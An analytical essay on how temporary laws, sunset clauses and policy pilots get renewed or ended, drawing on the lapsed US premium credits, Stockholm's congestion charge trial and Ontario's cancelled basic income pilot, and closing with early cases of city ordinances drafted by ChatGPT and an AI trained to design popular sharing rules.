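Supporters of an expiring policy can improve their chances by attaching its renewal to a bill that must pass by a deadline, such as one that funds the government. Members who dislike the policy must then decide whether stopping it is worth a shutdown. In autumn 2025, Democrats tried to save the premium credits this way.

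### How the enhanced premium credits ended

The enhanced credits began in 2021 as a temporary measure to help people through the pandemic, according to CBS News. They lowered the share of income that households had to pay for a benchmark plan, capped that share at 8.5 percent for everyone, and abolished the income limit of four times the poverty level. Suppose a 60-year-old earns $65,000, just over the old limit, and the benchmark plan costs $14,000 a year. This person paid $5,525 with the enhanced credit and pays the full $14,000 without it.

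In 2022 Democrats extended the enhancement for three years through reconciliation, without any Republican votes. A permanent extension would have cost far more, and they were struggling to keep the bill small enough for all 50 of their senators to support it. When the extension ran out, Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. They could have renewed the enhancement by simple majority in their July 2025 budget law, but did not.

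Senate Democrats then refused to support a bill to fund the government unless it also extended the credits. The resulting shutdown lasted 43 days, then the longest in American history. A small group of centrist Democrats ended it in return for a promise that the Senate would vote on the credits. WHYY's *Senate rejects extension of health care subsidies* reports that vote, held on 11 December. A three-year extension won 51 votes to 48, with four Republicans joining the Democrats, but it needed 60.

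Republican leaders in the House had not allowed a vote on the extension, so four Republicans signed a discharge petition, which lets a majority of members force a vote. According to CBS News' *House approves 3-year Affordable Care Act tax credit extension* (2026), the bill passed in January 2026 by 230 votes to 196, with 17 Republicans in favour. The credits had already lapsed by then.

Majorities in both chambers had now voted to continue the credits. If they had been permanent, the same votes would easily have defeated a bill to abolish them. The comparison has limits. Some members may have voted yes only because they expected the extension to fail, and President Trump could have vetoed it.

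A permanent credit would have been harder to end, though perhaps not impossible. Republican leaders could have included its repeal in the July 2025 budget law, as they did with the energy credits, but that law passed the Senate only on Vice President Vance's tie-breaking vote. Three of the four Republican senators who later supported the extension had voted for the law, and any one of them could have defeated it by voting no.

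The end date also let opponents ask for something in return for renewal. Republican senators Susan Collins and Bernie Moreno proposed a two-year extension that excluded households with incomes above seven times the poverty level and charged everyone at least $5 a month. The main obstacle was that conservatives wanted new limits on abortion coverage in exchange plans, which Democrats refused. In early February Moreno said the effort was over, according to KFF Health News' *Senate Efforts To Revive ACA Subsidies ‘Effectively Over,’ Snubbing Millions*. If the credits had been permanent, conservatives would have needed 60 votes of their own to impose those limits.

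### What people did when the credits lapsed

Only about 5 percent fewer people signed up for 2026 than for 2025, but many who signed up never paid. KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) finds that the number of people who had paid for coverage in February fell 12 percent, from 21.8 million to 19.2 million. This was the first fall in seven years, though enrolment was still higher than before the enhancement began.

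People who kept their insurance mostly paid higher premiums for less coverage. Staying in the same plan would have cost the average enrollee 114 percent more, according to KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026). Many people moved to cheaper plans, so average premium payments rose by only 58 percent, but the average deductible, the amount a patient pays before insurance starts to pay, rose by more than $1,000.

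The Trump administration attributes the fall in enrolment to its efforts against fraud. The differences between states suggest that price mattered too. New Mexico, the only state to replace the lost federal credits in full, was also the only one where enrolment grew, by 14 percent. Eight other states replaced part of the credits, and all of them did better than the national average. In Ohio and Oklahoma, which replaced none, enrolment fell by about a third.

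All nine states that offered subsidies also run their own exchanges. State-run exchanges lost an average of 6 percent of their enrollees, compared with 15 percent in states that use the federal website. A crackdown on fraud would produce some of that difference if fraud was mainly a problem on the federal website, but it would not explain why enrolment grew in New Mexico while it fell in most other states with their own exchanges. Texas also fits the price explanation. It uses the federal website and offered no subsidy, but a state rule on how insurers set prices lets many people get a plan for little or nothing, and enrolment there fell by only 4 percent.

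New Mexico's response also shows that an expiry date can move a decision to another level of government. New Mexico could afford its response because it has a small exchange and large oil and gas revenues, but few other states could do the same.

The credits had not returned by early December 2026. The House that takes office in January will have more than 250 Democrats, and their leaders plan an early vote on restoring the credits, according to the Associated Press' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026). Even if the Senate agrees, Trump can veto the bill. On election night he posted a picture of a red hat with the word "VETO". Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer sees early signs that some Republicans will cooperate.

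### Tax cuts that stayed and a child credit that did not

The budget law that did not extend the premium credits also made permanent most of the 2017 tax cuts that were due to expire. Other well-known American laws with end dates have had equally mixed outcomes.

| Policy | End date | Who governed at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on some assault weapons (1994) | 2004 | Republicans | Lapsed |
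| Tax cuts of 2001 | 2010, then 2012 | Democrats in 2010, both parties in 2012 | Mostly permanent |
| Individual tax cuts of 2017 | 2025 | Republicans | Mostly permanent |
| Larger child tax credit (2021) | 2021 | Democrats | Lapsed |
| Enhanced premium credits (2021) | 2022, then 2025 | Democrats in 2022, Republicans in 2025 | Renewed once, then lapsed |

Both sets of tax cuts had end dates mainly because of the budget rules. A bill passed through reconciliation may not increase the deficit beyond the years the budget covers, usually ten, unless 60 senators agree to waive the rule. A tax cut that expires within those years satisfies the rule.

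An end date also makes a tax cut look cheaper. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports that 23 sections of the 2017 law lowering individual income taxes were due to expire in December 2025. The law's official cost over ten years was $1.5 trillion, but it would have been $2.2 trillion without any of its end dates. Critics said Congress would probably renew the cuts, so the true cost was higher. When Congress renewed them in 2025, Senate Republicans measured the new bill against a forecast that assumed the cuts would continue, which made renewal appear to cost nothing. Republicans therefore didn't count the cost of the later years in either 2017 or 2025.

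Most of the 2001 tax cuts survived under a Democratic president. Barack Obama wanted to end them only for high earners, but if Congress did nothing, taxes would rise for almost every household that paid income tax. So in 2010 he agreed to extend all the cuts for two years. At the start of 2013, Congress made them permanent for individuals earning up to $400,000 and couples earning up to $450,000. The expiry date gave Obama enough leverage to raise taxes on the rich, but neither party was willing to let the whole law lapse.

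The larger child tax credit lasted the shortest time. For 2021 Congress raised the credit from $2,000 a child to $3,000, or $3,600 for children under six, and made the full amount available to parents with little or no income. From July to December the government paid half of it in monthly instalments of up to $300 a child. Many supporters expected that no politician would dare stop the payments once parents were receiving them.

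Renewing the 2021 expansion of the child tax credit required the votes of all 50 Democratic senators, and Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused. Had the expansion been permanent, he could not have abolished it alone. The share of children in poverty, by a Census Bureau measure that counts government benefits, rose from 5.2 percent in 2021 to 12.4 percent in 2022, partly because other pandemic payments also ended. Parents had received only six monthly payments, and no organisation comparable to the hospital lobby depended on the money.

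As with the premium credits, a majority was not enough to renew the assault weapons ban. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then turned against it, and the Senate rejected it 90 to 8. The ban expired that September.

These cases suggest that a temporary policy is most likely to survive when its expiry would hurt most households at once and both parties want to keep much of it. Otherwise, its survival depends heavily on who governs when it expires. But these cases are famous, and may not represent the many temporary laws that lawmakers renew or drop with little public attention.

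### What happens to temporary laws in general

Temporary laws are much older and more common than the recent disputes suggest. Most American colonies had committees in the 1770s to report on laws that were due for renewal. Gersen finds end dates in laws on immigration, farming, bankruptcy, energy and many other subjects, and describes several different outcomes:

- The Maryland legislature passed a temporary law on rents in 1717 and kept renewing it until 1733, when the lower house refused.
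- Congress gave the Bankruptcy Act of 1800 a term of five years, but disliked it so much that it repealed the law after three.
- The law that let independent prosecutors investigate senior federal officials, first passed in 1978 for five years, was renewed several times before Congress let it lapse.
- Congress extended the expiring parts of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for three months in late 2005, then renewed most of them in March 2006.

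A temporary provision can be renewed for almost two decades and still expire. Congress made most of the renewed parts of the Patriot Act permanent, but a few kept an end date, and those lapsed in March 2020 after the House and Senate failed to agree on changes.

The American states tried sunset clauses on a larger scale. Starting in 1976, about half of them passed laws that would close government agencies on set dates unless legislators reviewed and renewed them. The laws were meant to remove agencies that had outlived their purpose. Gersen reports that the idea soon fell out of favour because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi judged in 1982 that they had abolished only trivial regulations, which would probably have gone anyway.

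Texas kept its system, and since 1977 it has abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged or transferred about 50 more, but it usually renews the agencies it reviews. The reviews often lead to changes in how an agency works, which may be more useful than closing it. But Texas's record offers little evidence that an end date alone will make legislators drop a policy that has defenders.

The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1787 that this limit would force members to debate the army regularly and let the opposition warn the public. Congress has nevertheless funded an army ever since. Gersen finds Hamilton's argument plausible but unproven, since a later legislature might repeal a clearly harmful permanent law anyway, and legislators may examine a temporary law less carefully because they expect to see it again.

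Gersen still favours temporary laws where lawmakers are unsure what will work. When the law comes up for renewal, they can use what they have learned since the first vote, and any panic that influenced that vote has had time to fade. This is the main argument for provisional adoption, but it depends on someone collecting the evidence and legislators paying attention to it.

### Whether an end date wins support

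An end date might also make a law easier to pass. Opponents know they will get a second chance to stop it, and supporters may accept the risk that it will expire because they expect its beneficiaries to help defend it later. Earlier research suggested that bills with sunset clauses were more likely to pass, but that could be because sponsors added the clauses to bills that were already popular.

Underhill and Ayres tested the idea with an experiment on 1,639 American adults in autumn 2019. Each person read about one proposed law, on either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid. The researchers randomly varied whether the law was liberal, conservative or neutral, and whether it had no end date, a fixed one, or one that depended on an evaluation of the law. This produced 18 versions, with about 91 readers each.

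A sunset clause did not increase support on average. It made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. Liberals also became more likely to think that the sponsors meant well and that a future Congress would change the law if it failed. Underhill and Ayres call this difference a "sucker" effect because only one side compromises.

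It is unclear how far this result applies beyond the experiment. Legislators bargain with people they know and can demand other concessions, while the participants only rated a proposal. Liberals may also have cared more about the two issues, or been more interested in testing whether a policy works. A similar study of other issues under a Democratic president would help to show whether ideology or the circumstances of 2019 explain the difference.

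Anyone who supports a law because it is temporary is relying on a real chance that it will end. If lawmakers routinely renew such laws, these supporters dropped their opposition and got little in return.

### What repeated deadlines cost

Every deadline gives interested groups another reason to lobby. Suppose a tax break is worth *v* a year to an industry, which values each year's benefit at a fraction *δ* of the previous year's. If the tax break is certain to last forever, it is worth *v* ÷ (1 − *δ*) to the industry today, or $100 million when *v* is $10 million and *δ* is 0.9. If it is certain to end after three years, it is worth $10 million + $9 million + $8.1 million = $27.1 million.

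The industry should therefore spend less to win a temporary tax break than a permanent one. But legislators can collect donations again at every renewal, and Gersen notes that a series of short deals may bring them more than a single long one. A legislator who wants to keep the donations coming has little reason to let the tax break expire or to make it permanent.

The saving is also small if everyone expects renewal. If the industry sees a 90 percent chance that Congress will make a three-year tax break permanent when it expires, the break is worth $92.7 million to the industry, nearly as much as a permanent one. The saving therefore depends on whether people believe the end date, as does a firm's decision about whether to adapt to a subsidy.

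An expiry date does not necessarily increase total lobbying, because opponents of a permanent law also spend money trying to repeal it. If a law will expire in three years, opponents have little reason to attack it in the second year, since they can block its renewal more cheaply in the third. A short term may therefore give a new policy time to show results before opponents attack it. Gersen expects both sides to treat a law with a ten-year term as permanent at first.

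Uncertainty about whether a policy will be renewed makes it harder for people to plan. Insurers set their 2026 prices in the summer of 2025 without knowing whether the enhanced credits would continue, and many raised prices because they expected healthier customers to leave. Households had to choose plans while Congress was still arguing about the credits. KFF's *Cost Concerns and Coverage Changes* (2026), a survey of people who had exchange plans in 2025, found that half of those who returned for 2026 said their health costs were "a lot higher". Most expected to cut back on basic household expenses.

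A deadline can also turn a law that almost everyone supports into a bargaining chip. In 2017 the Texas legislature finished its regular session without renewing the board that licenses the state's doctors, though nobody wanted to close it. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, had held up the renewal to force a special session on a bill restricting which public bathrooms transgender people could use. In the special session, the legislature renewed the board, but the bathroom bill failed.

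In 2003 Israel's parliament passed a one-year measure that denied most Palestinians from the occupied territories the right to live in Israel with their Israeli spouses, and then kept renewing it for 18 years. In July 2021 renewal failed in a 59–59 tie. The Likud party had long supported the measure but voted against it to embarrass the new government, so the lapse was almost no evidence of whether the policy worked. Parliament passed a new version the following March.

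### When lapse is a real possibility

The consequences of missing the deadline probably matter most. If they are intolerable, as when a state loses the power to license doctors, lawmakers will renew the policy even if they dislike it. The enhanced premium credits could lapse partly because the original credit remained in place, so the exchanges stayed open. An expiry clause is more credible if it returns people to an earlier policy that still works. A gradual phase-out would also help. If a $1,000 subsidy falls by $200 a year after the end date, families have time to adjust, and no single cut is large enough for either side to exploit.

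Lawmakers should also have to vote on the renewal separately. In July 2025, a Republican who wanted the tax cuts to continue had to accept the rest of the budget bill. A weak policy can be renewed because it is in the same bill as a popular one, and a popular policy can expire when the bill containing its renewal fails, as happened with the assault weapons ban.

Whether an expiring policy survives depends heavily on how many votes renewal requires, but a higher threshold does not favor good policies over bad ones. In the US Senate, 41 opponents can end an expiring policy that most members want to keep. In a parliament where the governing party controls a majority, the government can usually renew a temporary law it likes, as British governments have done with the income tax every year. In such a parliament, an end date is most likely to matter after a change of government or when some of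 the governing party's own members object.

The first term has to be long enough to produce evidence but short enough to end before people have built their plans around the policy. Two or three years might be enough to see the main effects of a monthly family benefit. A subsidy for factories that take four years to build may have no term that meets both conditions. Lawmakers should also avoid an expiry date just after an election, when members who have lost their seats may decide whether to renew the policy without facing voters again.

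Finally, lawmakers need the evidence before they vote on renewal. They can require an independent evaluation six months before the end date and say in advance which results would count as failure. They can also require official cost estimates to include the cost of renewal, which would have added $700 billion to the estimate for the 2017 tax law. A legislature can still ignore an unfavourable evaluation, but if renewal requires a separate vote, members who want to keep the policy will have to defend that choice in public.

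## Whether pilots and trials can be ended

By the time lawmakers vote on renewing a temporary policy, many people know whether they gain from it. Governments can get this knowledge earlier by running a pilot, which applies a policy for a limited time, or only to certain places or groups, to learn whether to adopt it more widely.

### How a trial changes the later vote

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that a trial can change the result of a vote even if it reveals nothing new about the policy's overall effects. Suppose 100 people vote on a policy under which each winner gains 2 and each loser loses 2. Forty of them know they will win. The other 60 know that 20 of them will win, but not which 20. Each of the 60 has a one-in-three chance of gaining 2 and otherwise loses 2, an average loss of about 0.67, so all 60 vote no and the policy fails. If the government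 runs a trial anyway, 20 of the 60 discover that they are winners, and a majority of 60 now wants to keep the policy.

A trial can also turn a majority against a policy. Suppose only ten people are sure to win, and each winner gains 3 units. Of the other 90, 20 will win and 70 will lose two thirds of a unit each, but nobody knows in advance who will win. The 90 expect to gain 0.15 units on average, so all 100 people vote yes. After the trial, the 70 losers know they have lost and vote to end the policy. They outvote the 30 winners, even though the winners gained 90 units in total and the losers lost only about 47, because each person has one vote regardless of how much they gained or lost.

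Without a trial, voters are more likely to correct the mistake of adopting a bad policy than the mistake of rejecting a good one. Once they adopt a policy, they learn how it affects them and can repeal it, but if they reject it, they learn nothing about its effects that would give them a reason to vote differently next time.

The difficulty is getting the trial started. In the first example, the 60 uncertain voters would reject a trial too, because they can foresee that the winners will keep the policy and leave most of the 60 with a lasting loss. If each winner paid 1.5 into a fund for the losers, everyone would gain, but once the winners know who they are, they have the votes to refuse to pay. Fernandez and Rodrik note that authoritarian governments imposed the trade reforms of Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey against the wishes of business, which later became the reforms' strongest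 defender.

Support after a trial does not prove the policy was a good idea. A comment in the same journal, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), points out that people move into the activities a reform favours. They will then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it with full knowledge of how it would affect them. Coate and Morris's subsidised firm behaves the same way.

### Why people accept or refuse a trial

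When nobody knows whether a policy will work, being able to reverse it is a good reason to try it. Suppose a policy is equally likely to leave everyone 3 a year better off or 4 a year worse off. Over ten years, each person would expect to lose 5, so people would reject a permanent version. With a one-year trial, each person expects to lose 0.5 in the first year and then has an even chance of gaining 3 a year for nine more years, so the trial is worth 13 to each of them. Any loss from switching back makes the trial worth less, and it stops being worthwhile once that loss reaches 26 per person.

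Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, studied economic reform in Eastern Europe after communism. They found that gradual reforms may be easier to start than reforms made all at once. They also advised ordering the steps so that each one creates a constituency for the next. In an earlier version of the paper, they added that gradual reform can become harder to reverse because firms invest in response. This is an advantage for a government that wants its reforms to last, but voters who agreed to the first step because it was reversible may later be unable to reverse it.

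Voters may also refuse a trial because they share control over what happens afterwards. Strulovici (2010), in *Learning While Voting*, identifies two risks that someone deciding alone doesn't face. Other voters may end the policy even if it turns out to suit a particular voter, or keep it even if it doesn't.

Uncertain voters in a large group can give up on a new policy much sooner than a person deciding alone would. Suppose the existing policy pays everyone 1 a year. A new one pays an average of 2 a year to the people it suits and nothing to the rest, and someone it suits takes about two years to find out. A person deciding alone, who discounts the future at 5 percent a year, would continue with the new policy until the chance that it suits them had fallen to about 8 percent. In a very large group that decides by majority, uncertain voters would give up on it when that chance had fallen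 to 50 percent.

Strulovici shows that a group can correct this by requiring more votes to continue a trial the longer it lasts, on a schedule set at the start. If the policy is good, more people should discover that it suits them as the trial goes on. Legislatures are unlikely to adopt exactly this rule, and laboratory evidence also suggests caution about such designs. In *Collective experimentation*, groups using simple majority voting did better than groups using a different rule that theory had identified as best.

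### Stockholm's seven-month trial

Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised that there would be no road tolls during the next term. The mayor broke that promise after the Social Democrats needed the Green Party's support to govern the country and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charges in Stockholm. Eliasson (2014) reports in *The Stockholm congestion charges* that opponents proposed a referendum because they were confident of winning it. Politicians scheduled the vote for September 2006, after the trial.

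The trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Drivers paid the equivalent of €1 to €2 each time they crossed the inner-city boundary on a weekday, up to €6 a day. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22 percent, compared with an official target of 10 to 15 percent, and queues shrank by 30 to 50 percent.

The charge had been off for more than a month when Stockholm voted, and 53 percent of valid votes were in favour of keeping it. About half of the neighbouring municipalities held votes too. With those included, a majority opposed the charge, but the municipalities where it was more popular mostly did not vote. All the parties in Stockholm had promised to follow the city's result. The same election brought centre-right parties to power in the city and the country, and although they had opposed the charge, they restored it in August 2007. As part of the deal, the revenue went towards a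 new bypass.

The table shows how many people said they would vote for the charge, excluding those who did not know. The figures are from Eliasson (2014), *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*.

| Survey | Stage | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | During the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | After the charge returned | 65% |
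| 2011 | Charge well established | 68% |

Stockholm's voters would probably have rejected the congestion charge in 2005. Edinburgh voted on its own proposed charge before trying it, and a clear majority said no, according to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*.

### Learning that a policy works, or getting used to it

Support for Stockholm's charge does not seem to have risen only because people saw the queues shrink. The belief that the charge reduced congestion became somewhat more common when the trial began, but it did not grow between 2006 and 2007, when support rose by another 12 points. By 2010 that belief was back to roughly its 2004 level, while support remained high.

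Support also more than tripled from its lowest level among people who said the charge had no effect on congestion. Among car owners who often paid the charge, support rose from 15 to 53 percent. Eliasson concludes that neither self-interest nor belief in the charge's effects explains most of the change.

Loss aversion is one alternative explanation. Before the trial, drivers compared a new cost with a possible gain in time, but afterwards, ending the charge would have meant giving up time they had already gained. Debate about the charge also changed. The share of newspaper articles that were positive rose from 3 to 42 percent, and people may have come to see the charge as an environmental measure rather than a tax. Some fears, such as overcrowded trains, also turned out to be groundless. A question about congestion would not measure this kind of learning, though Eliasson doubts that it can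 explain such a large rise in support in every group.

People's memories don't help much in choosing between these explanations. In 2006, 29 percent of respondents planned to vote yes and said they had become more positive that year. Asked again in 2007, only 13 percent of voters remembered becoming more positive in 2006. Drivers also seem not to have noticed about three quarters of the reduction in their own car trips.

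It matters whether support rises because people learn that a policy works or because they get used to it, since they could get used to a bad policy too. If support rises during almost any trial, a vote at the end is biased towards keeping the policy. One test would compare trials that met their targets with trials that missed them. If support rose equally in both, learning could not be the main cause. Another test would tell people in a city without a congestion charge about Stockholm's results and measure whether their support rises. Surveys in Helsinki and Lyon found attitudes similar to those in Stockholm before its trial, so news of success elsewhere had apparently not persuaded many people there, although they may not have heard it.

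### Ontario's cancelled basic income pilot

In April 2017, the Canadian province of Ontario started a basic income pilot that was due to last three years. It paid about 4,000 people on low incomes in and around Hamilton, Thunder Bay and Lindsay, and more than 2,000 others formed a comparison group that received no payments, according to The Conversation's *Basic income a no-brainer in economic hard times* (2018). A single person could receive C$16,989 a year and a couple C$24,027, with C$6,000 more for someone with a disability.

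The Progressive Conservatives promised during the 2018 election campaign to let Ontario's basic income pilot continue. On 31 July, about a month after they took office, the social services minister, Lisa MacLeod, announced that it would end. The government claimed the pilot did not work, but nobody could yet know whether it did. Researchers had completed only the initial survey of participants, National Observer reported.

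The recipients were angry, but they made up only about 0.03 percent of Ontario's population, too few to worry a government with a new majority. Hardly anyone else had experience of the payments. Stockholm's trial, by contrast, affected everyone who drove into or out of the city centre.

Recipients' commitments did not save the pilot, but they may still make ending it expensive. In March 2024 a court allowed participants to bring a class action for up to C$200 million. They argue that the government broke a contract in which they agreed to complete surveys and share details of their lives in return for the payments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario faces class-action lawsuit for cancelling basic income program*.

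### New York's toll

New York's congestion charge resembles Stockholm's, but the state did not put it to a referendum or give it an end date. Governor Kathy Hochul paused a $15 toll in 2024, then approved a $9 version after that year's elections. It began on 5 January 2025 and applies to drivers entering Manhattan south of 60th Street.

| Siena College poll | December 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
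| New York City voters | 32% for, 56% against | 42% for, 35% against |
| Voters across the state | 29% for, 51% against | 33% for, 40% against |

Opinion improved more in the city, where more people had direct experience of the toll. But Siena asked different questions in its two polls. In December, it asked whether people supported the governor's decision to introduce the toll (Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025)). In March, it asked city voters whether the toll should stay or go, so keeping it meant no change. Quinnipiac asked voters that month simply whether they supported congestion pricing, and found 41 percent in favour and 54 percent against (Streetsblog NYC's *Thursday's Headlines* (2025)).

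The toll is a pilot only in federal law, because it needed federal approval and got it through the Value Pricing Pilot Program. President Trump's administration tried to revoke that approval, but Judge Lewis Liman ruled in March 2026 that this was unlawful. The government appealed, arguing that it must be free to change its priorities. However, a legal expert cited by Yemi in *Trump DOJ scrambles for new excuse after judge’s 'breathtaking' rebuke* says that neither the agreement nor the law behind the program states that the government can withdraw whenever it likes. The "pilot" label alone therefore did not let the government end the toll.

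Nessen (2026) reported in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* that in mid-November the toll was still running and the same administration offered $100 million in grants that other cities could use for similar schemes.

### Pilots that start a policy instead of testing it

Governments sometimes run pilots for reasons other than deciding whether to adopt a policy. *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) used documents and 31 interviews to examine three English health and social care programs from the mid-2000s, and found four purposes: testing whether a policy works, starting to put it into practice, showing other places how to do it, and learning how to run it. A government can pursue the last three without considering whether to stop.

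One program gave people who needed social care a budget to spend on services they chose. Thirteen local authorities took part, and researchers randomly assigned more than 1,300 people either to receive a budget or to continue with ordinary care. In October 2006, less than a year after the program began, a new minister, Ivan Lewis, announced that individual budgets would become national policy. Local staff had to prepare for the national policy while explaining to people in the comparison group why they could not have a budget yet.

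The results showed that the budgets were less cost-effective and harder to introduce than officials had expected. *Policy experiments* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) reports one researcher's recollection that some people at the first presentation refused to believe the findings. By then the minister had already decided to adopt the policy. That decision may have been reasonable, since a minister might think that disabled people should control their own care even if it costs more. But in that case the government needed a trial only to learn how to run the policy, not to decide whether to adopt it.

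Another program, with more than 6,000 participants, tested equipment for monitoring patients at home. An official said the department had avoided calling it a pilot because a pilot has an end. Prime Minister David Cameron called the trial "a huge success" before the researchers published their findings. The published studies found fewer deaths and hospital admissions among people who used the equipment to monitor their health, but they also found that adding it to standard care was not cost-effective.

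Three programs cannot show how common this is. Ettelt and colleagues chose them with the health department's help, partly because their evaluations were unusually thorough. Pilots with weaker evaluations probably give ministers even less reason to wait for the results.

### What makes a pilot easier to end

Stockholm, Ontario and the individual budgets program differed in who decided and in what they knew at the time.

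| Pilot | Scale | Length | Who decided | Were the main results in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm charge | All drivers crossing the boundary, with some exemptions | Seven months | City voters, then the new governments | Yes |
| Ontario basic income | About 4,000 paid, over 2,000 in the comparison group | Three years planned, cancelled after about 15 months | New provincial government | No |
| English individual budgets | Over 1,300 people in 13 areas | 2006 to 2008 | New minister | No |

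A small pilot creates few defenders, so a government can end it easily, but the government can also end it before learning anything. It may also fail to change many votes. In Fernandez and Rodrik's first example, the uncertain voters already know that a third of them would gain, and a pilot with a few participants would just confirm this. It would persuade voters outside the pilot only if it also showed which kinds of people gain. In a full-scale trial, each person learns directly whether they gain, but everyone also has time to get used to the policy.

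Stockholm's seven-month trial of a congestion charge was long enough to show the effect on traffic, which fell immediately and settled at a lower level within weeks. It was too short for many people to change jobs or move house because of the charge. A basic income pilot needs years to show whether people retrain or find better work, and a new government may take office in that time. Ontario started its three-year pilot little more than a year before an election. Starting just after an election would have given the researchers a better chance of reporting before the government changed.

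A government can protect participants in a pilot by setting aside the money for the whole term at the start. Someone who begins a two-year course because of a basic income could then finish it even if a new minister dislikes the program. Cancelling early would save little, so the government would have less reason to do it before the results arrive.

As with a temporary law, lawmakers should define failure in advance and settle who will decide. Stockholm had a traffic target that anyone could check, and the parties' promise to follow the referendum made it hard for the election winners to ignore the result. Ettelt and Mays (2015), in *Advice on commissioning external academic evaluations of policy pilots*, recommend first clarifying why the government is running the pilot. Because support can rise as people get used to a policy, the criteria should include measured results as well as opinion.

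People also need a working arrangement to return to, as with the premium credits. When Stockholm switched off its charge, drivers could use the same roads without paying. A pilot that replaces a public service is harder to undo if the old staff have left. A comparison group helps because someone has to keep providing the old service to it. Without one, the government has to pay to keep the old service ready. Suppose this costs £5 million a year during a two-year pilot, and rebuilding the service later would cost £40 million. Spending the £10 million makes financial sense if the pilot has more than a 25 percent chance of ending.

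## What changes when an AI system designed the policy

A government can give an AI-designed policy an expiry date or run it as a pilot, like any other policy. But as of early December 2026, no government was known to have reached the renewal date of an AI-designed policy. At least two cities had passed laws that a chatbot mostly wrote, and one had rescinded its law within months. Conclusions about how AI design affects reversal are therefore mostly inferences from older policies, a laboratory game and a few cases in which officials used automation for other purposes.

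### What governments have adopted

Governments more often use AI to apply a policy than to design one. An AI system that applies a policy handles individual cases under rules that people chose, for example by picking out claims for an inspector to check. A city can switch off a fraud detector and keep paying the same benefits, but ending a benefit that an AI system designed takes money away from households.

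Writing the text of a law is also different from designing it. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance that stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, later revealed that ChatGPT had written it. *This Brazilian city passes its first-ever law drafted by AI chatbot ChatGPT* (Singh, 2023) reports that the idea was Rosário's and that the chatbot turned a 49-word prompt into a bill. *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (Global Voices, 2024) adds that the text included some of the AI's suggestions, so ChatGPT may have helped a little with the design too.

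Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in Georgia, came closer to adopting an AI-designed policy. In December 2025 its city manager, Lee Spell, found rules for data centres that DeKalb County, also in Georgia, had proposed, and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them for Kingsland. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), which draws on Spell's chat logs, reports that the chatbot wrote most of the ordinance, including its standards for water and noise. Before the vote, one council member praised the ordinance as "really good work" without knowing who had put it together. The council passed it 3–0 on 9 March 2026.

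The ordinance allowed large data centres in "heavy industrial" zones, but Kingsland has no such zones (Raw Story, *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'*, 2026). The city also held no public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions, although Spell maintains that this decision may not have needed one. Eleven days after the vote, a businessman asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. The council received an "overwhelming response" from residents (Gibbs, *Florida businessman suspends data center plans in Camden County*, 2026), and the commander of a nearby submarine base also objected. The businessman withdrew the request in early May.

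By then the city was considering a 90-day suspension of the ordinance, as News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) reported. The council later rescinded it, according to Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*. This shows that a partly AI-designed policy can be reversed, but it is weak evidence about policy feedback. The ordinance was two months old, one landowner had tried to use it, and nobody had built anything. The council also had a procedural reason to withdraw it, whatever members thought of the rules. DeKalb's commissioners took much longer over their own proposal, discussing data centre rules for about a year before unanimously rejecting them, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026).

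ChatGPT also wrote a Kingsland ordinance on backflow, the leaking of used water into the public supply. It included a $25 annual registration fee, which the city's water superintendent thinks should have been a one-time charge. The mistake is small, but a city that has budgeted for the yearly revenue has a reason not to correct it.

There may be more such laws. Transformer sent over 150 requests for chatbot transcripts to more than 120 local governments, and only Kingsland handed over a full history. Larger governments also have plans that could lead to AI-designed policy. The Trump administration is reportedly planning to draft federal transport regulations with Google's Gemini (McQue, *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*). The United Arab Emirates is setting up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to change how it conceives and drafts laws, with human oversight as one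 of its principles, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Neither plan is yet known to have produced a policy whose main rules an AI system chose.

### An AI system trained to win votes

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence of what an AI system designs when its goal is popularity. It describes a system trained to share out money in a game in the way most players would vote for.

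People played online in groups of four, for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same number (2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group). Each player decided how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a sharing rule then divided it among the four. If the rule divides the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back 0.4 of a coin, and so does each of the other three. Each player therefore earns more by keeping their coins, even though contributions increase the group's total earnings.

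The researchers recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. The AI designer then tested different sharing rules on these simulated players and learned by trial and error which rules won more votes. The researchers then tested its rule on new people, used the results to improve the simulated players, and repeated the process.

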